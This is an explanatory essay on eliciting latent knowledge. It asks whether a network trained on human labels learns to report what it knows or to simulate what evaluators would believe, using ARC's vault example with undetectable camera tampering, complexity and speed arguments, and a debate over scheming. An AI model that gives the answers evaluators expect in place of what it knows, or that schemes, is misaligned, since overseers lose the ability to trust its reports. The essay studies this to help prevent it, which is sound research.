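# Whether trained neural networks would learn to simulate human judgement instead of reporting what they know

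## Two ways a trained network could answer questions

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a neural network to report what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Developers commonly teach a network to answer questions by collecting questions with answers that people have written or approved, then adjusting the network's parameters, by a procedure called gradient descent, until its answers match. The network could learn to match them either by putting what it has worked out about the world into words or by predicting what a person would say. The two methods give different answers only when people are mistaken, which is also when an answer from the network would be most useful.

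The problem's name and standard form come from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked through the case of an imaginary vault. Their terms are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) introduces the same two rules under the same names to motivate a new training method.

### The vault

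The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them instead. The system is built around a *predictor*, a network that acquires knowledge of the world by being trained to predict observations. The predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast rates well.

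Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or feed the camera a false picture, and its forecast video would look as good as that of a real defence. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on that, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every camera. They also think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

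The predictor, however, had to forecast correctly. To predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the network must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on informal signs, such as a feature of the network's computation correlating robustly with a fact, and that correlation being part of why the network predicts well. ARC also considers only clear-cut questions, such as whether the diamond is gone after a thief swaps it for a fake and runs. It sets aside puzzles about identity, such as whether the diamond is gone if a thief replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

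They add a *reporter* to get at this knowledge. The reporter is a part of the network, or an added network, trained to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. This was mostly a thought experiment in 2021, but something close to it now exists. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer ordinary-language questions about a language model's internal activations, which they took as input. The trained models could uncover secret knowledge that fine-tuning had put into the model whose activations they were given.

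A reporter needs training data, but people can't reliably answer questions about plans they don't understand. ARC's baseline therefore uses only *checkable questions*, whose answers the people labeling the data can reliably verify. A weak AI runs the vault for a while. It may try to tamper with the sensors, but so clumsily that anyone watching can tell. People label these episodes and the reporter is trained on the labels. The developers hope it will then answer hard questions as well as it answers easy ones.

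Paul Christiano described this recipe before the vault example appeared, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He imagines an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner would like to hear about the merger. Christiano called the rule that would mention it the "intended policy", and the rule that gives whatever answer scores well the "instrumental policy".

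### Translation and simulation

To describe the two rules precisely, ARC supposes that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Each dependency has probabilities attached, so one can observe some variables and work out how likely the values of the others are. ARC acknowledges that real networks are messier, but a Bayes net is a possible way to think about at least parts of the world, and it lets us describe exactly what each reporter computes.

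Suppose the predictor's net has a variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The person's net is coarser and has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

The *direct translator* is a reporter that answers by converting the predictor's information into human terms. Here it searches the points for the one that holds the diamond and checks which of the person's options covers that point. It then fills in the person's variable with the predictor's information and answers from that variable.

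The *human simulator* is a reporter that answers with what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions, and the forecast of the rest of the video from the predictor, and feeds them into a copy of the person's net to reach that conclusion. It does not use anything else the predictor has worked out, even that a theft took place.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the contrast mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Let Y be the fact in question, and let P be the probabilities the network assigns given what it observes. An answer y is honest if P(Y = y) is at least as large as P(Y = y′) for every alternative y′, meaning it is the network's own best guess. Their "evaluation simulator" instead gives the evaluator's best guess, based on what the evaluator can observe. They chose the broader name because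 the evaluator need not be human.

A direct translator reports what the predictor has concluded, so its answer can be false if the predictor is wrong. One false answer is therefore poor evidence of a human simulator. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs a case in which the network has the right information but still gives the answer a mistaken human would give.

Translation is difficult when there is an *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the concepts a network uses to model the world and those people use. Finding the vault's diamond on a grid is easy by comparison. ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, calls mapping between the network's model and a person's the core difficulty. The textbook example is a network that models the world as atoms while its owner thinks in solid objects, though Christiano and colleagues consider such a deep physical mismatch unlikely.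 A network might also forecast events from abstract principles of sociology that never mention what any single person believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches too messy to describe this way, where the network's internal quantities match no concept a person would recognise. The rule that turns internal state into "the diamond is gone" could then be long and intricate.

### Four cases

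Let the question be "Is the diamond still in the vault?", and suppose that the predictor has tracked the diamond correctly throughout.

| Case | What the camera shows | Truth | Person's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | A robber carrying the diamond out | No | No | No | No |
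| Obvious camera tampering | A picture of the diamond, which rips and exposes an empty pedestal | No | No | No | No |
| Undetectable tampering | The diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last row. That row follows an example in *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account of a contest for solutions, which compares a safe diamond with a stolen one whose hacked camera produces identical footage. If a person also can't interpret the actions, the human simulator has the same usable evidence in the first and last rows, so it must give the same answer in both. The direct translator uses the predictor's internal state, which differs between the two rows.

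Correctly labelled examples of tampering, as in the third row, would teach a reporter to expose only the tampering that a person can see just as well as they would teach it to expose tampering in general. A developer could easily overrate them for this reason.

The developer also cannot add the last row to the training set with its correct label. Anyone able to label it "no" from the footage would have noticed something wrong, so the case would belong in the third row. In practice, people either leave such a case out or label it "yes", and that wrong label favours the human simulator outright.

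### Why the training data cannot decide

Gradient descent lowers the loss, which measures how far a network's answers are from the labels. In situation s, h(s) is what a person concludes, and t(s) is what the predictor knows about s, put into human terms. A person supplies the label for s, so the label is h(s). The human simulator outputs h(s), so it makes no errors on the training set. The direct translator outputs t(s), so it makes no errors wherever t(s) = h(s). The developer uses only questions that people can check, so that t(s) = h(s) throughout the training set. Both reporters then have the same loss, and adding more examples of the same kind doesn't change that.

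Having people grade the reporter's answers, instead of writing example answers for it to copy, does not obviously help. Christiano points out that a network could still learn to produce whatever earns a good grade, and would then answer badly wherever the graders cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

Better-informed labels help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a trusted person to operate the vault, try to deceive the other people watching, and then label the result. The operator knows about tricks that the watchers missed, so a reporter that simulates a watcher gets some answers wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough person, who checks for every trick a human operator might have thought of, and it would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. The last row of the table then covers fewer cases, but it still includes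 whatever the predictor understands and no person does.

Friedl and colleagues give the same argument for computer code. A network learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which happen to be right. It is then given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" both fit the training labels perfectly, but they give different answers for the new code. Their main theorem generalises the example. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training procedure does not favour any of the networks that perform optimally in training over the others, then the procedure may produce the evaluation simulator.

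The theorem establishes a possibility but not its probability. The paper rules out ontology mismatch by giving the network and the developers the same set of variables, so the tie does not depend on the network having concepts the developers lack. The result depends mostly on the assumption that training is "indifferent", but real training procedures reach some rules far more readily than others, depending on the network's architecture, its starting point and what it has already learned.

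*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a training procedure produce one rule rather than another when both fit the data equally well. When both reporters have the same loss, inductive bias determines which one a developer gets. ARC wrote in 2021, "It's not obvious which one gradient descent would find." ARC found it plausible at first sight that a reporter would translate, because the predictor has already built up an understanding of the situation. Christiano had called both rules natural to learn, and thought predicting people was especially natural for a network whose main task already requires it.

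### What "realistic" could mean

People who ask whether this worry is realistic may be asking any of three questions, and evidence on one may not answer the others.

Experiments can show whether current networks behave like human simulators, at least for particular networks and kinds of question. Harris and colleagues say recent evidence has made the gap between what a model represents and what it outputs an empirical matter. They cite findings that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that signals in a model's internal activations can predict whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. These findings support one premise of the worry about human simulators, that a network can hold information its answers leave out, but they do not establish that training on human labels turned any network into a simulator of the people who labelled its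 data.

The question may instead be about more capable networks, in which case the answer is a forecast. The vault example describes a system that plans better than its owner, and results from a weaker system carry over only if inductive bias stays much the same as networks grow and their concepts become less like ours. Opinion was already divided in 2021, when Christiano reported from his conversations that a large share of the optimists among machine-learning researchers expected to find some way of getting capable models to report their beliefs honestly, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the project. In an earlier post, *A problem and three ideas* (2021), Christiano said he did not know whether the problem was a fairly unimportant special case or one of the core difficulties of alignment.

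The remaining question is whether a safety method may rely on networks not becoming human simulators. The answer depends on how much assurance a developer needs, so two people who agree on every forecast can answer differently. Christiano and colleagues describe a kind of optimist who accepts that the problem will arise for superintelligent systems but is still fairly calm, because they expect weaker AIs, trained on work that people can follow, to help solve it first.

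ARC's researchers think it plausible that a combination of practical techniques would work in straightforward cases, though almost certainly not for large networks that have learned to run optimisation processes of their own. Yet they reject a training method if anyone can describe a coherent case in which it fails, however improbable. They fear that a method which works on systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon after systems pass that level, leaving too little time to find another.

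## The case that training favours direct translation

The optimists make an *average-case argument*, which is about what training will probably produce. They accept that both reporters fit the labels, but hold that the direct translator is easier to build. By the time anyone asks whether the diamond is still in the vault, the predictor has already inferred that a thief took it. A direct translator only has to find that conclusion and put it into words, whereas a human simulator has to ignore it, rebuild a person's whole picture of the vault, and process the footage again from the start.

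An "easier" rule could be shorter to write down or quicker to run. A short rule can still be slow, so the case for direct translation needs both comparisons. Both assume that the labels contain no errors, because mistaken labels favour the human simulator.

### Counting bits

In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, Christiano gives a formula for the answer of an idealised person. Let ω be what the person observes, s a possible course of events in the person's model of the world, and O(s) what the person would observe if s happened. Writing Pr for probability, the person's answer to a question q is

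HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, Pr(s | O(s) = ω)).

The person works out how likely each course of events is, given the observation, and uses those probabilities to answer the question. To compute this formula, a human simulator needs the starting probabilities, the function O, the function Answer, and an inference procedure. A direct translator also needs Answer, since it has to answer in the person's language. Instead of the rest, it needs a function f that converts the predictor's internal state z into the person's terms. Its answer is then Answer(q, f(z)).

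Let K(T|P) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the direct translator, if the program can use the predictor P without counting P's length. Let K(S|P) be the same quantity for the human simulator. Both programs contain Answer, so the comparison is roughly between the length of f and the combined length of a person's model of the world and a way to reason with it. Christiano and colleagues share the intuition that f is shorter. It has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, but it can leave out how the concepts relate to one another, because the predictor already models cause and effect.

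The gap should widen if the developer trains a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as where the diamond is. The translator then needs a definition of only one concept, while the simulator still needs nearly the whole human model, because people use all sorts of knowledge to interpret a video. ARC points out that even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, since a developer could train a general reporter to agree with it.

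If a learner gives each rule of length K bits a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K), every extra bit halves that probability. The translator and the simulator fit the labels equally well, so the labels don't change the odds between them, which stay at 2^(K(S|P) − K(T|P)) to 1 in favour of translation. A translator only 20 bits shorter than the simulator is favoured by about a million to one, and one 20 bits longer is disfavoured by the same odds.

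Gradient descent only approximates such a learner. It adjusts millions or billions of parameters in small steps rather than searching over programs. Christiano, in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, treats it as roughly a method that fits the data while keeping the parameters close to their starting values, and a short program may be far from that starting point. Developers can add penalties that favour simpler rules, such as weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training, but these don't measure description length either. The comparison of K(T|P) with K(S|P) is therefore a reason to expect one result over another, and its strength depends on how closely the measurable biases of real networks follow description length.

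### Counting computation

The argument from running time is more likely to hold for large systems. Inference can take a lot of computation, because to forecast what a camera will show, the predictor has to find the explanation that fits the evidence among what may be a great many candidates. A direct translator can reuse the result, but a human simulator needs the conclusion a person would reach, so it must run a new round of inference in the person's model to answer even a simple question.

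ARC's example of a trusted operator, who labels episodes after trying to fool the watchers, shows how much less computation direct translation could need. Suppose a person who searched could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the vault's camera, and the operator builds a trick around number 9. A human simulator has to check for all hundred to be sure of matching the operator's label. A direct translator can look up what vulnerability 9 does, because the predictor had to identify that to forecast the clean picture. Christiano and colleagues say this advantage may keep growing as the AI gets larger. A developer could exploit it by penalising the reporter for the time it takes.

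"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising the reporter for the computation the predictor has done before the reporter answers, so that the penalty is larger if the reporter waits for conclusions the predictor reaches late. In the example of the thief whose fake picture of the diamond eventually rips, a direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the picture will rip, because that determines what the person believes.

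But a different thief could settle what the person will believe before settling the diamond's fate. This thief first rigs the camera so that no clue can ever appear, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that the person will think so. Here it would report that the diamond is safe before the predictor had computed whether the theft happens. Such a reporter translates for some questions and simulates for others, depending on which finishes first, and a speed penalty would reward it if the shortcut ever saved time on the training questions.

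### Concepts the network already has

The optimists have a further argument if the network was first trained to predict human text. Such a network had to learn what people mean by "diamond", "stolen" and "camera". If it stores each of these concepts in a recognisable place, f can point to them instead of building them. Pointing to one item among a million takes about 20 bits.

A network may already have been trained on text that resembles honest answers. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano considers a model trained to predict both English and French, then fine-tuned to answer questions in English about French sentences. He notes that honest answers to these questions closely resemble text from the original training data, whereas convincing nonsense about French does not. He offers this as a reason to distrust a good result, since the training data would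 contain no similar text on subjects that no person understands and nobody has written about. He also suggests that if a developer rewards accurate answers on some topics and merely plausible answers on another, the easiest thing for the model to learn may be to tell the truth on all of them.

Pretraining teaches a network human concepts, but also a great deal about what people believe. A network that represents "there is a diamond in the room" may also represent "a person thinks there is a diamond in the room", and learning to report either one would be about equally easy. Christiano and colleagues raise this possibility for single neurons, and suggest that researchers might tell the two apart by examining how each neuron relates to other neurons. So pretraining could make direct translation easy to learn without making it easier than simulation.

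Simulation might still be more demanding than translation if the people supplying labels are hard to imitate. Many proposals for supervising advanced AI give the labellers AI assistants, and a reporter that predicts the resulting labels has to predict the assistants too. Christiano remarks in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* that a network cannot easily simulate another network as large as itself. Translation avoids this difficulty because the reporter works with concepts the predictor already uses. It is unclear how much this favours translation, since a reporter may be able to guess an assistant's verdict without reproducing its reasoning. In Christiano's illustrative figures, replacing a simple labelling process with an elaborate one raises the simulator's length from 1,000 bits to only 2,000.

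### Belrose and Pope on counting arguments

Some pessimism about training comes from counting the ways it could go wrong. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of this reasoning. If there are many more Xs than Ys to draw from, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to reporters, the argument would be that countless rules agree with the honest one on every question we can check but differ from it on others, so training will almost certainly find one of these rules instead of the honest one.

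Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue against this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They dispute the claim that future AIs will be schemers, systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme, while a system that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Belrose and Pope reply that the same argument would show that networks cannot learn to add.

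A neural network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 different functions fit all the examples. The share of these functions that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute, yet networks trained on the examples learn to add numbers they have not seen. Training can also produce networks that fit the data but generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data and fail elsewhere, and got test accuracy below 53 per cent on a task where guessing scores 50. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 per cent. The bad networks were usually close to the good ones in parameter space, but ordinary training did not lead to them.

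Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we know of no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. We could treat the two reporters as the only outcomes and give each a probability of one half, or count every rule that fits the labels as a separate outcome and conclude that an honest reporter is extremely unlikely.

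This is a good objection to any argument that human simulators are likely because dishonest rules are numerous. It is also a reason not to read a probability into the theorem of Friedl and colleagues, which assumes "indifferent" training. But the worry about human simulation has never depended on how many dishonest rules there are. Christiano and colleagues explicitly ignore rules such as "answer correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case say 'banana'", which they expect ordinary training to avoid. They worry about one rule that is regular, useful and possibly simple. A human simulator also generalises well in the usual sense, because it will match its labellers on any number of new questions. The success of networks on test data shows that training finds orderly rules, but this isn't evidence against human simulation, which is also orderly.

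Belrose and Pope also say that networks are biased towards smooth functions, whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly. They use this to argue against scheming, which requires a system to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices that it could escape. A human simulator never changes its policy in this way, but its answers can change abruptly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave a prize to Sam Marks for a proposal that uses this. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in each of ten thefts, twice as fast each time, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A direct translator would give nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, while a human simulator would report nine thefts and then a safe diamond, even though the world had barely changed. A bias towards smooth functions would favour the translator, provided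 that the predictor's internal state also changes smoothly. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes the state slightly but greatly changes what it describes.

Commenters on the essay defend a version of the counting argument in which simpler rules count for more. One, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, since a simpler specification leaves more bits free to take any value. The same commenter also makes the optimists' point about time, that deception takes more computation than honesty because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the story, but adds that this evidence against AI doom might be infinitesimal. The comment mentions GPT-5, so it dates from August 2025 or later.

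Part of the point about time also applies to a human simulator. The simulator itself doesn't need to track the truth, but the predictor does, so the whole network has to compute both the truth and the person's view of it. The extra computation is the simulation minus the translation it replaces, so the comparison is again between their running times.

Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, but their argument doesn't support a similar figure for human simulation. They also observe that if "simple" means "likely to result from this training procedure", calling a rule simple proves nothing further, and if it means something else, one has to show that training favours that kind of simplicity. The same applies to optimists who say that direct translation is simpler.

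### Letting the predictor grow

Christiano and colleagues answer the argument from description length by keeping the person fixed and enlarging the predictor. The human simulator needs the person's model, a method of inference, and a way to extract the video from the predictor. None of these depends on n, the number of variables in the predictor's net, so K(S|P) stays below some fixed number h. The length of the translator may depend on n. If it keeps growing with n, it eventually exceeds h, and simulation becomes the shorter rule.

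ARC describes a hypothetical predictor that models the world in low-level physics and a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. The reporter's task gets harder as more layers, such as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields, separate the person's concepts from the predictor's. An appendix works through a simpler case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor models every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and know objects by their behaviour, such as "moves diagonally at speed 1". A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, which takes space in proportion to the number of cells, whereas a human simulator stores only how the objects behave, which grows more slowly. The simulator's running time also grows more slowly, because the translator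 has to check every cell in a pattern while people use coarser observations as the objects get bigger.

The growth in this example depends on the patterns having few regularities. A pattern of a million cells takes about a million bits to describe if it has none, and far fewer if it has many. A translator might also identify a concept by a few facts about it, without spelling it out. ARC suggests describing diamond as a configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle, and then searching the predictor for whatever fits. The search could take a lot of computation, though, and ARC does not know whether anyone can state such requirements in a way that rules out a human simulator, which could satisfy them by making up suitable answers.

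Speed penalties have a similar problem as the predictor grows. If the predictor's net has 10^13 variables, the translator may have to look at many of them to answer almost any question, and even a quick operation on each adds up. One reply is that the simulator's work grows too, since simulating a thorough person requires hard inference. ARC's counterexample is a training set on which inference is easy. The simulator's computation then stays fixed, so a large enough predictor makes translation slower than simulation. Adding hard questions may not help, because they have to be hard for the simulator but easy for the translator, and an encrypted message, for instance, could be too hard for both.

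ARC is less confident about this counterexample than about its others. Christiano and colleagues say that it "offers much more hope", and they cannot rule out a clever training set on which direct translation is fast enough for training to select it over human imitation. They later say that penalising slow reporters seems to give direct translation "meaningful advantages" over human imitation, though not enough to solve the problem alone. They would even be content if the fastest reporter used direct translation only as one step, because the developer could then try to extract that step.

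Optimists can reply that ARC has assumed the growth and nobody has observed it. ARC gives no measurements of how a translator's length or running time changes with the size of a network. It says that its physics example "isn't particularly realistic", and that the growth would have to stop eventually because the physical world has finite complexity. Several counterexamples in its account of the prize contest also depend on the assumption, since they apply only if simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. ARC also doubts that the best solution would always be purely translation or purely simulation. In discussing a proposal to compress the predictor's state, it expects the best compressor in practice to use something like translation in some places and something like human imitation in others.

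To support the growth argument, ARC notes that researchers already cannot interpret parts of existing language models, and that networks may become harder to understand as they pass human ability. The worry was reasonable in 2021, but a network that researchers find hard to interpret may still contain human concepts in a form that training can easily find. ARC also explains why problems might appear later than its examples suggest. Most of a real network's parameters do not belong to one unified model of the world, so a method that fails on a tidy Bayes net at 10^9 parameters might keep working on a messy network until 10^12, a figure ARC calls a caricature. Judged by the average case, the growth argument shows that direct translation can lose to simulating human judgement, but not whether it would at any size developers will reach.

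### A predictor that already models people

A more immediate difficulty is that K(S|P) is conditioned on the predictor. The comparison counts only the complexity that each reporter adds to the predictor, and the optimists' case assumes that the simulator must add a model of a human. But a predictor that forecasts a world with people in it will already have learned such a model, and Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse it.

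Christiano gave illustrative numbers for the two models' complexity in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*. If the shared world model takes a trillion bits, the simulator might need only 1,000 more to point to the part that represents the answers people give. The translator might need 10,000 more to specify how language relates to the rest of the model. For the idealised learner, the odds would then be 2^9,000 to 1 in favour of simulation.

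He also proposed a fix. A network that contains both a translator and a model of people has in effect learned human language twice, because its model of people includes how they speak. So the developer could specify the translator first and use it to help fill in the human model. In the first stage, the learner specifies both reporters and half the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. In the second stage, it fills in the rest, but considers only world models in which the two reporters agree on the training questions. If only one in 2^10,000 possible human models uses language correctly, this requirement reduces the bits needed by 10,000, so the second stage takes N/2 − 10,000. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator alone.

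Christiano was unsure that the method would work in practice. He wrote that at best it would remove the bias towards the simulator, and the developer would need something else to make training favour the honest reporter.

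## The case that training favours human simulation

Even if a developer made the two reporters equally easy to learn, training could still favour the human simulator, because people make mistakes when labelling, and the simulator reproduces those mistakes while a direct translator contradicts them. The optimists' comparison of the reporters' lengths and running times leaves this out because it assumes error-free labels. Pessimists add that if a network's predictor already models people, the network may need to learn little more to simulate human judgement.

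### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A *systematic label error* is a mistake in the training answers that follows a pattern a learner can predict. For example, labellers might always say the diamond is safe when a thief has put a good photograph of it in front of the camera. If the predictor has detected the photograph, every such label trains the network away from the honest answer.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), illustrated the problem with the example of an AI that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person, User1, places objects in front of the AI's camera. Another, User2, presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. The developers hope the AI will learn what a strawberry is from the button presses. But each press is the last step in a chain of causes, in which a farm grows a strawberry,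 User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it, judges it to be a strawberry and presses the button. The concept the developers want the AI to learn comes from near the start of that chain.

Concepts from further down the chain fit the evidence better. "Whatever makes User2 think of a strawberry" covers the real strawberries and also any plastic fake that got into the training set, which the concept "strawberry" can't account for. Yudkowsky also imagines that User2 slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. Most observers would see this as random noise, but an AI that understood the control room could learn that a peel on the floor makes a positive label more likely. The rule "whatever gets the button pressed" therefore fits best.

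Experiments by the AI wouldn't correct this. If it made a realistic plastic strawberry to find out whether plastic ones count, User2 would press the button, and the result would favour the wrong rule. Yudkowsky also points out that the problem may appear late, because a network can learn the better-fitting rule about User2 only once it is capable enough to model her. Before then, a network that can model strawberries but not people may learn the concept its developers meant and pass every test they give it.

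Random errors in the labels are much less of a threat than systematic ones. Researchers have trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, and the networks still did well as long as the correct label was slightly more common than any single wrong one. Random errors also penalise the two reporters equally, since neither can predict them. When an error is systematic, the wrong label is the usual one for that kind of case, and more data of the same kind makes the pattern easier to learn.

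### How many mistakes it takes

Label errors trade off against simplicity in an idealised learner that gives every rule a starting probability based on its length in bits. After seeing the labels, the learner in effect adds to each rule's length the number of bits needed to encode the labels using that rule's predictions, and it prefers the rule with the smallest total.

Let there be N yes-or-no labels, a fraction e of them systematically wrong in ways the predictor sees through. The simulator predicts every label, so it pays nothing beyond its own length. Assume the translator is calibrated, meaning that it gives probability 1 − e to the label agreeing with its answer. It pays log₂(1/(1 − e)) bits for each label that agrees and log₂(1/e) bits for each that does not. The expected total is N × H(e), where H is the binary entropy:

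H(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)).

Now suppose N is 1,000,000 and the simulator takes 50,000 more bits to specify than the translator, because it has to include a model of a person.

| Systematic error rate | Wrong labels | Translator's extra bits for the labels | Simulator's extra length | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | about 45,400 | 50,000 | Translator |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 80,800 | 50,000 | Simulator |

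The two rules tie at an error rate of about 0.56 per cent. This break-even rate falls as the dataset grows, because the simulator's penalty for length is fixed while the translator's penalty grows with each new batch of errors. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the simulator overtakes the translator after about 1.1 million labels. With a billion labels, some 2,500 systematic errors would be enough. Christiano argues in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that if developers keep collecting data, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will end at the simulator however strongly its inductive bias favours translation.

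The example understates the case for honesty by offering the learner only two rules. A network could translate in general and add an exception, such as "say yes if there is a photograph in front of the camera". If all the errors followed one simple pattern, the exception might take only a few hundred bits, and the reporter would stay honest everywhere else. The pessimists' argument works only if human error is so varied that a model of the person is the shortest way to describe it. This is plausible, because people go wrong for many reasons, but neither Yudkowsky nor ARC estimates how long the list of exceptions would be.

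The rate e counts only the mistakes that the network understands better than its labellers do. Christiano gives the example of a labeller who counts the chairs in a room and misses one that stands behind something else. People who study the video later miss it too. If the predictor has not noticed the chair either, the translator gives the same wrong number and is not penalised. So e can rise as networks improve, even if the labels stay the same.

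Christiano and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's argument in an appendix on data errors, but they don't consider bad labels the deepest part of the problem. If training favours the translator when the labels are perfect, it will also do so when there are few enough mistakes, and developers can try to keep mistakes below that margin. If training doesn't favour the translator, even perfect labels may produce a simulator. So Christiano and colleagues first want to know how large the margin is. In the invented example it is 0.56 per cent, and all of it comes from the 50,000 bits that the simulator uses to model a person.

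### A model of people inside the predictor

A predictor trained on human behaviour already contains a model of people. If the reporter can use that model, and the two reporters become equally long, the translator loses its advantage in length. It then needs about 21 more bits than the simulator to account for a single predictable error among a million labels, which for the idealised learner means odds of about 2.7 million to one against the translator. If the simulator is 9,000 bits shorter, as in Christiano's illustrative figures, the learner favours it even when the labels contain no errors.

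Christiano and colleagues discuss this reuse of the predictor's model of people in an appendix on weight-sharing, the use of the same parameters by two parts of a network. They accept that reuse is likely but set it aside in their research. A developer might find a way to prevent it, but the reporter could then build its own model of people, and this would still be a shorter rule than the translator if the translator is complicated enough. They therefore regard a reporter that models people unaided as the harder case, and want a remedy that works against it as well as against reuse.

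That order of work makes sense for people who want a method that never fails, but reuse deserves more weight in a forecast of what training will probably do. The case of the unaided simulator depends on the translator getting steadily longer as the predictor grows, which nobody has observed. Reuse requires only that the predictor models people, and any network that predicts human text well must do this to some degree.

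A predictor that models people might also help the translator. One of ARC's proposals rewards a reporter for helping to compress the predictor, on the theory that a good translator reveals much about the predictor. ARC's counterexample is a predictor too simple for this to help, but a predictor that models people cannot be that simple. Christiano and colleagues are still sceptical, because a human simulator describes how people answer questions as completely as a translator does, and so compresses the predictor's model of people equally well. The translator would have to offset its extra length by compressing other parts of the predictor better.

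#### Christiano's example of a copied human

Christiano's example shows why it is so hard to make translation as simple as reuse. In it, f is a network with parameters θ₁ that answers questions the right way. He treats a person as another network, H, with parameters θ₂ that gradient descent has tuned so that H approximates f. The person answers ordinary questions well but fails on strange ones. A developer now trains a new network and wants it to compute f without the person's failures.

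The new network also has to predict other things about the person, which requires knowing θ₂ exactly. In the simplest version, it sometimes receives brain scans that reveal θ₂ directly. Once it has learned θ₂, it needs to learn almost nothing more to answer questions as the person would, but it must also learn θ₁ to answer them correctly.

This seems wasteful, because θ₂ was trained to match f. Someone who understood that training process could probably work out f from θ₂, so the two sets of parameters together should contain little more information than θ₂ alone. If the network could store both in the space needed for one, copying the person would save no space. But Christiano knows of no way to do this.

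The obvious method is to store θ₁ and rerun the process that turned f into an imperfect human copy. Rerunning it for every question would take far too much computation. The rerun also needs the copy's starting parameters, which are as numerous as those in θ₂, although a suitable starting point might be easier to find if many lead to the same result. Human learning may also include what biological and cultural evolution contributed. If that took much more computation than training the AI, Christiano thinks any approach that depends on repeating it is doomed.

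His two-stage method avoids storing the two together, but the training procedure must then establish how few possible human models agree with the translator. A network that learned about people by trying many candidate models would make this comparison as it learned, but one that copied θ₂ from brain scans, a few bits at a time, would never have tried a second candidate. Christiano thought a separate process would have to make the comparison, and he didn't know what it would look like or whether it was possible. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up that came out of work with Christiano, identifies many problems with his method and patches some of them.

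An optimist may object that a network trained on text may learn to reason as people do and apply that reasoning directly to the world, without acquiring a theory of labellers. It would then answer a question about the diamond by reasoning about the diamond, not about the person who asked. But a network that has learned from human text also represents what people believe, so it could report either the fact or the belief. Which one it reports depends on which is easier to reach. The objection is right, though, that a network with a model of people need not use that model by default to answer questions.

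### Telling people what they want to hear

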